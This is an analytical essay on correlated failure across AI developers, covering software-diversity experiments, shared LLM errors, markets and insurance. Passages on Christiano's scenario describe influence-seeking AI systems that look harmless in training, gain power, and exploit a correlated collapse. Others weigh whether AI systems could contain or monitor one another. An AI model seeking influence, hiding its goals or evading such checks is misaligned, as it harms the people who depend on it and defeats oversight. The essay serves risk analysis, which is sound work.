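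In use, the programs receive many different inputs. On average, one program fails with probability E[θ], and two programs fail together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of difficulty, Var(θ), is E[θ²] − E[θ]², so:

chance that both fail = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero if every input that can occur is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, it is positive, and separately written programs will fail together more often than independence predicts.

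Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs.

| Input | How often it occurs | Share of programs that fail on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

The average program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but here they do so 0.37% of the time, 110 times as often. Once one program has failed, the chance that a second fails on the same input rises from 0.58% to 64%, because the input is probably one of the hard ones.

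The two-state model of AI risk follows the same equation, with the state of the shared technology in place of the input. The difficulty is 91% if the technology is unsafe and 1% if it is safe. The square of the average failure rate is 1% and the variance of the difficulty is 7.29%, which add up to the 8.29% chance that two developers both fail.

Making every program more reliable does not remove the problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of possible programs to fail. To get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, engineers would need 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. And if an input causes more than half of possible programs to fail, adding programs makes the majority more likely to fail on that input.

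### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own measure of difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, and a covariance replaces the variance:

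chance that both fail = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. In a hypothetical example, half of all inputs involve geometry and half involve timing. Programs written with method A fail on 3% of the geometry inputs and 1% of the timing inputs, and programs written with method B do the reverse, so every program fails on 2% of inputs overall. Two programs from the same method fail together on 0.05% of inputs, slightly more than the 0.04% that independence would give, but a program from method A and one from method B fail together on only 0.03%.

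So separate systems can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, found the same for hardware whose failure rate varies with its surroundings. To get this benefit, engineers have to find methods that are likely to fail on different cases, and working in separate buildings or for separate companies does not ensure this.

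*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each separately built version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

### Programs for a missile defence system

In the best-known experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment.

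The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference program. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

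Programmers with different training still made some of the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every common fault they examined affected programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this type of software, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several mistakes that others made.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. They gave the original specification to five agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The agents used 23 different models in total and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

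Twenty-seven of those 48 programs made no mistakes in a million inputs. The others often failed together.

| Programs | Number of programs | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 27 | about 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, 2026 | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| AI agents, Python only | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| AI agents, Rust only | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| AI agents, Pascal only | 13 | 3 | 419 |

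A joint failure here is an input on which at least two programs fail. Ron and colleagues also compared the failing programs in pairs. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) when they came from different agents, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) when they came from the same agent. Using a different company's agent therefore made only a modest difference.

The experiment covers only one specification, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language. The specification has been public for decades, so some models may have learned from the same published solutions. If so, the result would imply less about new problems, but it would also be an example of shared training data causing shared mistakes.

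### The circle mistake

Most of the agents' joint failures came from one geometry problem and were concentrated in two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the agents' programs found the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

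The smallest circle that contains three points is the circle that passes through all three, unless one angle of the triangle is greater than 90 degrees. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through all three is much too large. For example, a circle of radius 1 contains the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.2), but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 2.6. A program that uses the larger circle would therefore wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

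Random tests were unlikely to expose this fault, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A single test with three points almost in a line could have exposed it.

The agents also made mistakes because the specification does not make clear which of two ways to measure an angle programmers should use. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but all the programs compared numbers to limited precision, and some programs from one Gemini model gave different answers from the reference program in borderline cases. Clearer wording would probably have prevented those failures.

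Knight and Leveson suggested that their students made some of the same mistakes because parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and because compilers and ordinary tests may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. They did not think that flaws in the specification explained the shared mistakes. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. Others remembered that three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees.

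### What a majority vote can fix

Combining programs may be safer than using one alone, even if they fail together more often than they would by chance. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the average group of three student programs was about ten times as reliable under majority voting as the average single program. The results varied widely, and some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

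Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three AI-written programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

A large part of this improvement came from voting's success at overruling one very bad program with unusual faults. That program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures behind the average of 387. Without it, the average single program failed 173 times, and the published figures imply that groups without it averaged between 112 and 140 failures.

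Voting was much less useful against the circle mistake, because the wrong answer wins when most programs in a group make the same mistake. The 5,452 groups that failed did so about 416 times each on average. Eighteen individual programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If all 18 had the same fault, two or more of them would appear in 5,406 groups, close to the number that failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers first discarded solutions that failed basic tests. Among the rest, 66% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain.

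| Programs in the vote | Share of problems solved completely | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | – |
| 3 | 90% | 43% |
| 5 | 91% | 44% |

When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the improvement it would have brought if failures had been independent. Combining models helped much more than changing the prompt. Even asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference to which tests its programs failed.

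Joint failures were also more common on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. On these inputs, 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance. But the researchers had about twice as many tests of this kind, which alone makes an overlap easier to detect. The result is therefore only weak evidence that systems become more alike in extreme conditions.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

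Multiple-choice exams let researchers compare far more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

On HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University, when both models in a pair answered a question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong answers, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

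Random choice is a weak baseline because exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. If 75% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong answer and 12.5% choose each of the other two, two of these models choosing independently will agree 59% of the time. Tempting answers could therefore explain much of the agreement without any further similarity between the models.

Some pairs of models agree far more often than others. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points.

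More accurate models also agreed more, even when different companies had built them. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. Being from the same company added only 2 points. Accurate models may agree more because they miss mainly the questions with the most tempting wrong answers. They may also agree because the answer key is wrong on some questions, in which case they could all be right.

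Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger models had more distinctive failures in programming. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers among questions that both models had missed, while Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test. Together, the studies do not clearly show whether more capable systems will fail in more similar ways.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none, because the models tended to reject the same applicants.

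#### A measure of how differently models write

Choosing models from different companies does not ensure diversity, so a direct measure of it would be useful. Tieman and Markou propose one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models, collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, and then used a file compressor to look for patterns shared by pairs of models.

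Let C(x) be the size of text x after compression, and C(xy) the compressed size of two texts joined together. The distance between them is:

distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,900 bytes together, their distance is (1,900 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.75. If they shared more patterns, the combined text would compress further and the distance would be smaller. Tieman and Markou also shuffled each answer's bytes and measured the distances again, which let them remove the part of the distance that came only from which characters the models used.

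They then tested the same models on ten unrelated sets of questions. Models that differed more in how they wrote were less likely to give the same wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The excess of shared wrong answers over chance was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar. Differences in the meaning of their answers hardly predicted shared mistakes.

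The relationship had the same direction on all ten sets, but was statistically clear on only four individually. It also depended on the correction for characters; without it, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction. Even the most different pairs gave the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of models chosen for their differences would be more reliable.

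### When difficulty looks like similarity

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge how researchers reach such conclusions. Two models can fail together simply because some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's equation implies. Whether their failures count as surprisingly similar depends on how much overlap the researcher chooses to expect.

Two models' mistakes can be correlated just because some questions are harder than others. If each model gets 20% of questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 5% of them wrong, while the other half are hard and each gets 35% wrong. Each model still gets 20% wrong overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each half, both will be wrong on 6.25% of all questions, and their mistakes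 will have a correlation of 0.14.

Jo and colleagues allowed for this with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty setting d for each question, along with a value a for how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. The expected chance of a correct answer is:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

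The function Φ turns any number into a probability. Here θ stands for ability, not the failure rate in Eckhardt and Lee's equation, and a higher d makes a question easier. The researchers subtracted the expected result from each actual result and checked whether the differences were still correlated across models.

They applied this to both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Most models looked strongly correlated before adjusting for question difficulty. The adjustment greatly reduced the correlations and made some slightly negative.

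#### A uniform group can hide its own likeness

Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the same models whose similarity they wanted to measure. If nearly all the models have the same flaw, the questions that expose it will look hard, so the result doesn't rule out that the models were unusually alike.

For example, suppose ten models all miss the same 20 questions out of 100 because of a gap in their common training data. A researcher who sees only these models will conclude that the 20 questions are hard and the other 80 easy, and that this fully explains the shared mistakes. If the researcher adds ten models with different training data, and these answer the 20 questions correctly, the comparison will show that the first group shares a weakness.

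Jo and colleagues showed that how similar models' mistakes look can depend on which other models are in the comparison. In one test, they trained 40 random forests, which are simpler than language models, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Random forests combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes, but their mistakes seemed unrelated when the researchers analysed the forests alone. The similarity appeared once the researchers added other kinds of model, including 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random. The same thing happened when they started with only OpenAI's language models and gradually added others.

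They also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question properties makes the models look independent. However much data researchers have, they still need to judge which properties to allow for, because they will never find similarity if they allow for every possible property and will find it almost everywhere if they allow for none.

On HELM, Jo and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations, because the models differed mainly in overall ability and the researchers could not tell from the data whether they also shared particular weaknesses. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two groups that matched who had developed them, not their strengths in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that the models on this leaderboard have some real similarity that question difficulty does not explain.

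They advise researchers to include varied models and questions, to decide from theory what the comparison should allow for, and to check whether the result holds under several reasonable choices. The compression study follows part of this advice. It uses the other models' choices on each question to allow for tempting wrong answers, but its baseline still treats all questions as equally hard for a given model, which may exaggerate the average amount of shared failure. This matters less for the comparison between pairs, since every pair answered the same questions.

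The correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models call for similar caution, because *The Oracle's Fingerprint* defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two people who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, although neither had made a mistake. However, the study cites earlier research that found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, which unpredictable outcomes alone would not explain.

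### Why the cause matters

The reason systems fail together doesn't affect total risk. In the two-state model, controlling for the state of the technology would remove the correlation, but total risk would still be 14.4% because nobody knows the state in advance. Jo and colleagues' correction likewise helps explain joint failures but doesn't change how often they happen.

How to prevent shared failures depends on why they happen. If a task is hard for every known method, adding another developer who uses a known method will not help. Developers need to find better methods or keep their systems away from that task until they do. If the systems share a flaw that other methods avoid, developers can replace the faulty part or add a system built differently.

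The circle mistake was avoidable with existing methods, since 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes. A clear warning or one well-chosen test could have corrected most of the others. Making very capable AI systems behave safely might be a different kind of problem, one that no existing method can solve.

To tell whether an input is hard for any system or only for systems built a certain way, researchers have to test systems built another way. Littlewood and colleagues point out that an input's difficulty depends on how the teams develop their software. Questions that defeat every model trained on public web pages may look impossible until somebody tests a model trained on other data. If all the leading companies use similar data and methods, their models cannot provide that comparison.

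Variety also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against using several versions of the software for its 777 aircraft because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. AI companies face a similar choice, since working apart may prevent one company's mistakes from spreading to the others but also means that they can't correct one another.

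A system that differs from the others is also of little use if they can outvote it. Knight and Leveson describe a railway in Sweden that ran two programs and turned its signals red whenever they disagreed. This rule lets one correct program prevent an accident if stopping is safe, but it offers no protection when both programs make the same mistake.

### From wrong answers to catastrophes

These experiments give good reason to doubt that AI systems fail independently just because different companies build them, but they do not provide a correlation usable for calculating catastrophic risk.

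The experiments count failures on the same input, so they can miss the risk that two developers' systems both fail catastrophically on different inputs at different times. Suppose two companies' systems each fail disastrously once in 100,000 uses, always in different situations. A test that compared their answers would find no shared failures. But if each system is used a million times, both will almost certainly fail at least once, since the chance for each is 99.995%.

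The two-state model also involves a different kind of uncertainty, because it concerns a single unknown fact about the technology, whereas a test puts thousands of questions to models whose behaviour is already fixed. Researchers cannot sample that fact thousands of times to see how often developers fail together. They would need many separate generations of AI technology, some safe and some unsafe, with several developers using each.

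Wrong answers often come from missing knowledge or poor reasoning. An AI catastrophe might have the same causes, but it might also come from a system that understands what people want and does something else. Results on exam questions are weak evidence about that second danger. The workplace scenarios in AM-BENCH are more relevant to it, but they involve only ordinary misconduct.

The software experiments may be most useful for what they show about safety testing. All 48 AI-written programs had passed 200 tests, but 21 still had faults, many of which were the same. If several AI companies' tests all miss the same rare danger, their matching results will look like independent confirmation that the models are safe.

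## Whether one failure is enough for catastrophe or other systems could contain it

The total risks given for five developers assume that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. But other developers' systems might detect a dangerous system, cut it off from computer networks or limit the damage it does. A catastrophe would then require several systems to fail together, and correlation between their failures would usually make that more likely.

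The table applies different rules to the same five developers, each with a 10% risk of failure. A failure here means a system would cause a catastrophe if no other system stopped it.

| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Total risk if independent | Total risk in the two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41.0% | 14.4% |
| At least two | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 6.2% |

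When the risks are independent, usually only one system fails, if any do. The chance that exactly one of the five systems fails is 32.8% if the risks are independent and 4.3% in the two-state model. If the other systems can contain a single failure, most of the danger from independent risks disappears. Most of the danger in the two-state model remains, because if the technology is unsafe, the chance that at least three systems fail is 99.4%.

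Correlation lowers the danger only under the first rule here, partly because the risks are fairly small. If each developer had a 30% risk, the chance of at least two failures would be 47.2% with independent risks and only 30% if the systems always failed together, so correlation would lower the danger even if a catastrophe required two failures.

Containment might also work only some of the time. Let c be the chance that the other systems contain a lone failure, and suppose they can never contain two or more. Then:

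total risk = P(two or more fail) + (1 − c) × P(exactly one fails)

If c, the chance that the other systems contain a lone failure, is 50%, total risk is 24.5% with independent risks and 12.2% in the two-state model. Correlation still lowers total risk in this example unless c is above about 93%.

### The case that one failure is enough

One system might gain so much power that no other system could challenge it. *AGI and World Government*, by the research group Forethought, considers what might happen after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If AI then improves itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become, in effect, a world government. The paper also lists less extreme possibilities, such as competitors soon catching up.

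If the first system determines the outcome, as in the race between three developers, total risk in the running example is 10%, whether the risks are independent or correlated. An extra developer matters only if it changes who finishes first, how careful the leaders are, or whether anyone finishes.

The 41.0% figure assumes instead that every developer's system gets its own chance to cause a catastrophe. This can be true even if no system is dominant, as long as attacking is much easier than defending, as it might be with engineered diseases. If defenders stop 99% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeds is still 63%. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns that even a small fraction of misaligned systems might exploit technologies that favor attackers, so good AI could not always protect people from bad AI.

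*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that a defending AI needs at least all the capabilities that an attacking AI would need to threaten humanity's existence. If so, developers could not rely on a weaker system they understand well to contain a stronger one. They would need a defender as dangerous as the attacker, and would probably have to build it with the same leading methods, so it might fail for the same reasons.

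### The case that developers protect one another

Several developers can monitor one another in ways that a single project cannot. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a merged Western project with several competing ones. Competitors have a reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible. They also have the expertise to expose misconduct, which would make it harder for one project to hide a secret loyalty in its AI, such as a tendency to help its owners seize power.

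Forethought weighs these benefits against the danger that competing projects rush and neglect safety. It thinks regulation could limit the rush, and that a merged project might provoke China to speed up. It calls the question very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power in one project. The analysis therefore offers only limited support for the idea that AI systems would contain one another.

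Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) provides a more direct argument for containment. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one. Suppose one of five equally powerful systems turns against people and the other four remain loyal. If the assumption holds, people and their four systems should be able to keep roughly four-fifths of the influence.

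Christiano presented this as an assumption for an argument, not an established fact. Wei Dai, a commenter, doubted that people could always copy a subtle strategy they did not understand. An AI that defers to its users might also repeat their mistakes, while an unaligned AI exploited them. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

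Correlation weakens the argument further. In the unsafe state of the two-state model, 4.55 of the five systems fail on average. If all five are equally powerful, the systems that don't fail would hold about 9% of the power instead of 80%, so copying the attackers' strategies would protect very little.

Amodei objects to relying on a balance of power between AI systems because AI companies share training and alignment techniques that may fail in a correlated way, whereas people differ enormously from one another. He adds that all systems might even derive from a very small number of base models, since training is so expensive. Dung and Mai argue that layering safety techniques helps only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions. The same applies to other developers' systems, which are in effect another layer of protection.

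### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of an AI catastrophe that needs many failures. It describes a society that depends on AI throughout its economy, governments and armed forces. Christiano doubts that the most likely disaster is a single AI system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

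Some of these systems try to increase their own influence. They are hard to remove through training because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so they score as well as systems with the intended goals. Early on, they gain the most influence by being useful and looking harmless. A few fail openly, as when an automated company steals money. People get better at fixing small failures like this, so they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of the larger danger.

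In Christiano's scenario, people eventually depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once, which he calls a correlated automation failure. At that point, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from what follows a collapse than from continuing to behave well. The trigger would probably be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems malfunction in response and make the disturbance worse, which exposes more systems to conditions unlike those in their training and causes them to fail too.

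Failures in the two-state model are correlated only because the systems share a technology. In Christiano's cascade, one failure also helps to cause the next, so systems built with different methods could still fail together if they depend on one another. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs that followed similar rules briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off share prices.

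Richard Ngo and Wei Dai debated whether AI systems would let such a collapse happen. Ngo argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose, and so would police one another. He added that the world could not easily recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this does not make it likely. Dai replied that causing a catastrophe might become a faster or surer way for AI systems to gain influence than working within the rules. He also argued that they might not need much coordination, since many military commanders in early 20th-century China became warlords at around the same time without a common plan.

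Ngo's main question was whether a group of systems could coordinate on a catastrophe while others opposed it. This seemed difficult to him if each system had about as much power as a company has today, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. So several developers' systems might contain one another at first but stop as people gave them more power.

Christiano was also more hopeful about containment than the essay's title suggests. In the discussion, he wrote that even in the typical case where alignment fails, people would probably solve enough of the problem to build AI that defends them from other AI, at least for a while.

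### Adding a sixth developer

Whether a new developer is dangerous or helpful depends on which of these accounts is right. Suppose a sixth developer with a 10% risk joins the five in the two-state model, either sharing their technology or using a different one whose risk is independent of theirs.

| What it takes to cause a catastrophe | Five developers | Sixth uses the same technology | Sixth uses a different technology |
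|---|---|---|---|
| Any one system fails | 14.4% | 15.3% | 23.0% |
| More than half of the systems fail | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Every system fails | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.6% |

If one failure is enough for catastrophe, a developer with a different technology adds about ten times as much risk as one with the same technology, because it can fail in a new way. If a single sound system could contain all the others, adding the developer with a different technology cuts total risk by nine-tenths, far more than adding one with the same technology.

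The middle row is less encouraging for anyone hoping to balance AI systems against one another. If sound systems need to be in the majority, a single unusual developer hardly helps, because the other five can still overpower it. Adding developers with the same technology can even raise the risk slightly. In the two-state model, when catastrophe requires more than half of the developers to fail, total risk rises from 9.8% with three developers to 9.9% with five. If the risks were independent, it would fall from 2.8% to 0.9%.

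If Christiano's account is right, how much people entrust to AI matters as well as the number of developers. Another company selling the same technology could increase society's dependence on systems that may all fail in the same crisis. A different technology could keep essential services running, but only if it does not rely on the systems that have failed.

### Traders in a simulated market

Using models from different companies might not provide the variety that containment needs. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies this with language models that trade a single asset. Part of each model's trading corrects the price, by buying when the asset is too cheap and selling when it is too expensive. The study focuses on the rest, which includes reactions to recent trends and market commentary.

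If these other reactions are unrelated, one trader's mistaken purchase tends to cancel another's mistaken sale. If they are correlated, some of the error remains however many traders take part. Suppose N traders each have reactions with variance σ², and the average correlation between two traders is ρ. The variance of their average reaction is:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term on the right shrinks towards zero as more traders join. The second term, ρσ², does not depend on N, so diversification cannot remove that part of the risk.

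To measure it, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between the price and the true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its answers. They removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained and compared the remainder across all 21 pairs.

A single model had a variance of 0.021, of which diversification could not remove 0.010. By the formula, the average of seven such models would have a variance of 0.0116, compared with 0.003 if their reactions were independent. Combining seven models therefore removes less than half of the variance, and most of that reduction comes from the first few.

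Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability were more strongly correlated. Coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two capable models from different companies can be more alike than two weak models from the same company, so buying from more companies may not provide much protection.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The 21 pairs come from seven models, so they are not 21 independent observations. The study lists two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues did find that models from the same company shared more wrong answers, although it also found more agreement between accurate models.

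Some of the correlation may also come from models responding sensibly to the same information. The researchers removed only the models' response to the price gap, but the scenarios also varied trends and analysts' opinions. Two capable models that read an analyst's report correctly would react the same way, and this would count as correlated behaviour.

#### When agreement helps and when it harms

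Ross and colleagues also ran whole markets in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market combined copies of one language model with traders that bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced more of the random traders. Because the models had accurate information, their agreement made the market work better.

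In another test, every model received eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value of the asset was 25% to 30% too high. Prices in markets made up entirely of language models then strayed from the true value five to seven times as far as in markets with only random traders. All the models' orders pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were a harmless mixture, but with the false comments, only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5, and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest general ability scores in the study.

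These markets were much simpler than real ones, and the false comments told the models to trade on the lower estimate. Each market also used only one kind of language model, so the results do not show how well a mixture would have coped. The paper's theory suggests that mixing model families removes the effect of shared training but not of shared information. Suppose 40% of the variance in traders' reactions comes from how their own model family was trained, 30% from information that every trader sees, and 30% from individual quirks. Two traders from the same family then have a correlation of 0.7, and two from different families 0.3.

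The same could apply to AI systems that guard against one another. If one system turned dangerous and the others received accurate warnings, their similarity might help them respond quickly and in the same way. But if the dangerous system could fool one of them with a false report, the same report might fool the rest.

### How insurers treat many losses from one cause

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is below 0.2%. If the losses instead all come from one AI model that every company depends on, and that model has a 1% chance of failing each year, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

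Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that a single event causes losses across many policies at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI and aren't priced for it. The paper recommends that insurers track how much of their business depends on each model and commission simulations of AI catastrophes, as they already do for other disasters.

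They also recommend changes to contracts. Insurers could exclude losses they cannot yet afford to cover, such as those caused by a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. Aggregation clauses could specify when many losses count as one event, so that a single payment limit applies to all of them. Such clauses help insurers survive a correlated failure but leave their customers with more of the cost.

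Private insurance could not cover the largest disasters in this way. For those, Trout and colleagues suggest government guarantees, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens) and a mutual insurance fund owned by the leading AI developers. They warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers' sudden withdrawal caused a slowdown. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

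All of these arrangements work only if people survive to make and pay claims, so they are a useful model for accidents that society can absorb one at a time, but not for a single failure that nobody could contain.

### Doubts about the comparison with crops

People who worry about AI systems being similar often compare them to a monoculture, where a farmer plants only one crop. A disease that attacks that crop may ruin the whole harvest, whereas a farmer who plants several crops will probably save some. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this comparison alone is not enough reason to think shared algorithms are bad.

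Their main example is hiring. If every employer uses the same algorithm, that can change who misses out on a job, but not how many people do if the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose two employers each hire one of three applicants. One applicant ends up without a job whether the employers use the same ranking or different ones. Critics fear that with a shared algorithm, an applicant whom one employer rejects will be rejected everywhere, but the runner-up at the first employer may be the best remaining applicant at the second.

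This reply does not apply to catastrophic risk, because nothing fixes the number of disasters the way the number of jobs fixes the number of people hired. In that respect, AI catastrophes are more like crop failures. But the comparison holds only if a famine requires most of the harvest to fail. If one diseased field could kill everyone, planting many different crops would increase the danger, because more diseases could start.

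Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. Several algorithms that err independently can together make better choices than one algorithm of the same quality. But they point out that one organisation could combine different algorithms into a single system and do at least as well, though they are unsure whether this is practical. A shared algorithm also makes some faults easier to find and correct, because its results do not depend on a complicated interaction between many algorithms.

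An AI developer could apply the same idea by using systems built in different ways to check one another. This would provide some of the protection of a varied industry without adding another company to the race. It would work only if the checking system were capable enough to stop the one it monitors and different enough not to fail when that system does.

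## Whether other developers would carry on regardless

The claim that one developer adds little to the total risk assumes that its rivals would take the same risks with or without it. If its presence makes them hurry, it also shares responsibility for some of the danger from their systems.

With independent risks of 10% each, a fifth developer adds 6.6 points if the other four don't react. Suppose instead that they cut corners to keep up with it, and their risk rises to 11% each. Total risk is then:

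1 − 0.9 × 0.89^4 = 43.5%

The fifth developer now adds 9.1 points, and more than a quarter of that comes from its rivals' systems.

In the two-state model, the effect depends on what kind of mistake haste causes. Each reaction in the table raises a rival's own risk by about one point.

| How the other four react to a fifth developer | Points the fifth adds to total risk |
|---|---|
| They don't react | 0.87 |
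| They fail more often if the technology is unsafe (100% instead of 91%) | 0.87 |
| They make the shared technology more likely to be unsafe (11% instead of 10%) | 1.8 |
| They fail more often if the technology is safe (2.1% instead of 1%) | 4.6 |

A developer's haste does the most damage when it causes mistakes with technology that is otherwise safe, because other developers probably wouldn't have caused a catastrophe.

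Other developers' reactions also matter when one developer stops. In the two-state model, a 6.4% chance that its example leads the other four to stop would double the expected fall in total risk. If the risks were independent, the chance would have to be 19% to have the same effect. So the more correlated the risks are, the more the value of stopping depends on whether others follow.

### How competition could wear down safeguards

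Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could erode if companies measure their risk against competitors. In the first, one company abandons a safety norm and the others weaken their own safeguards to stay competitive, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone.

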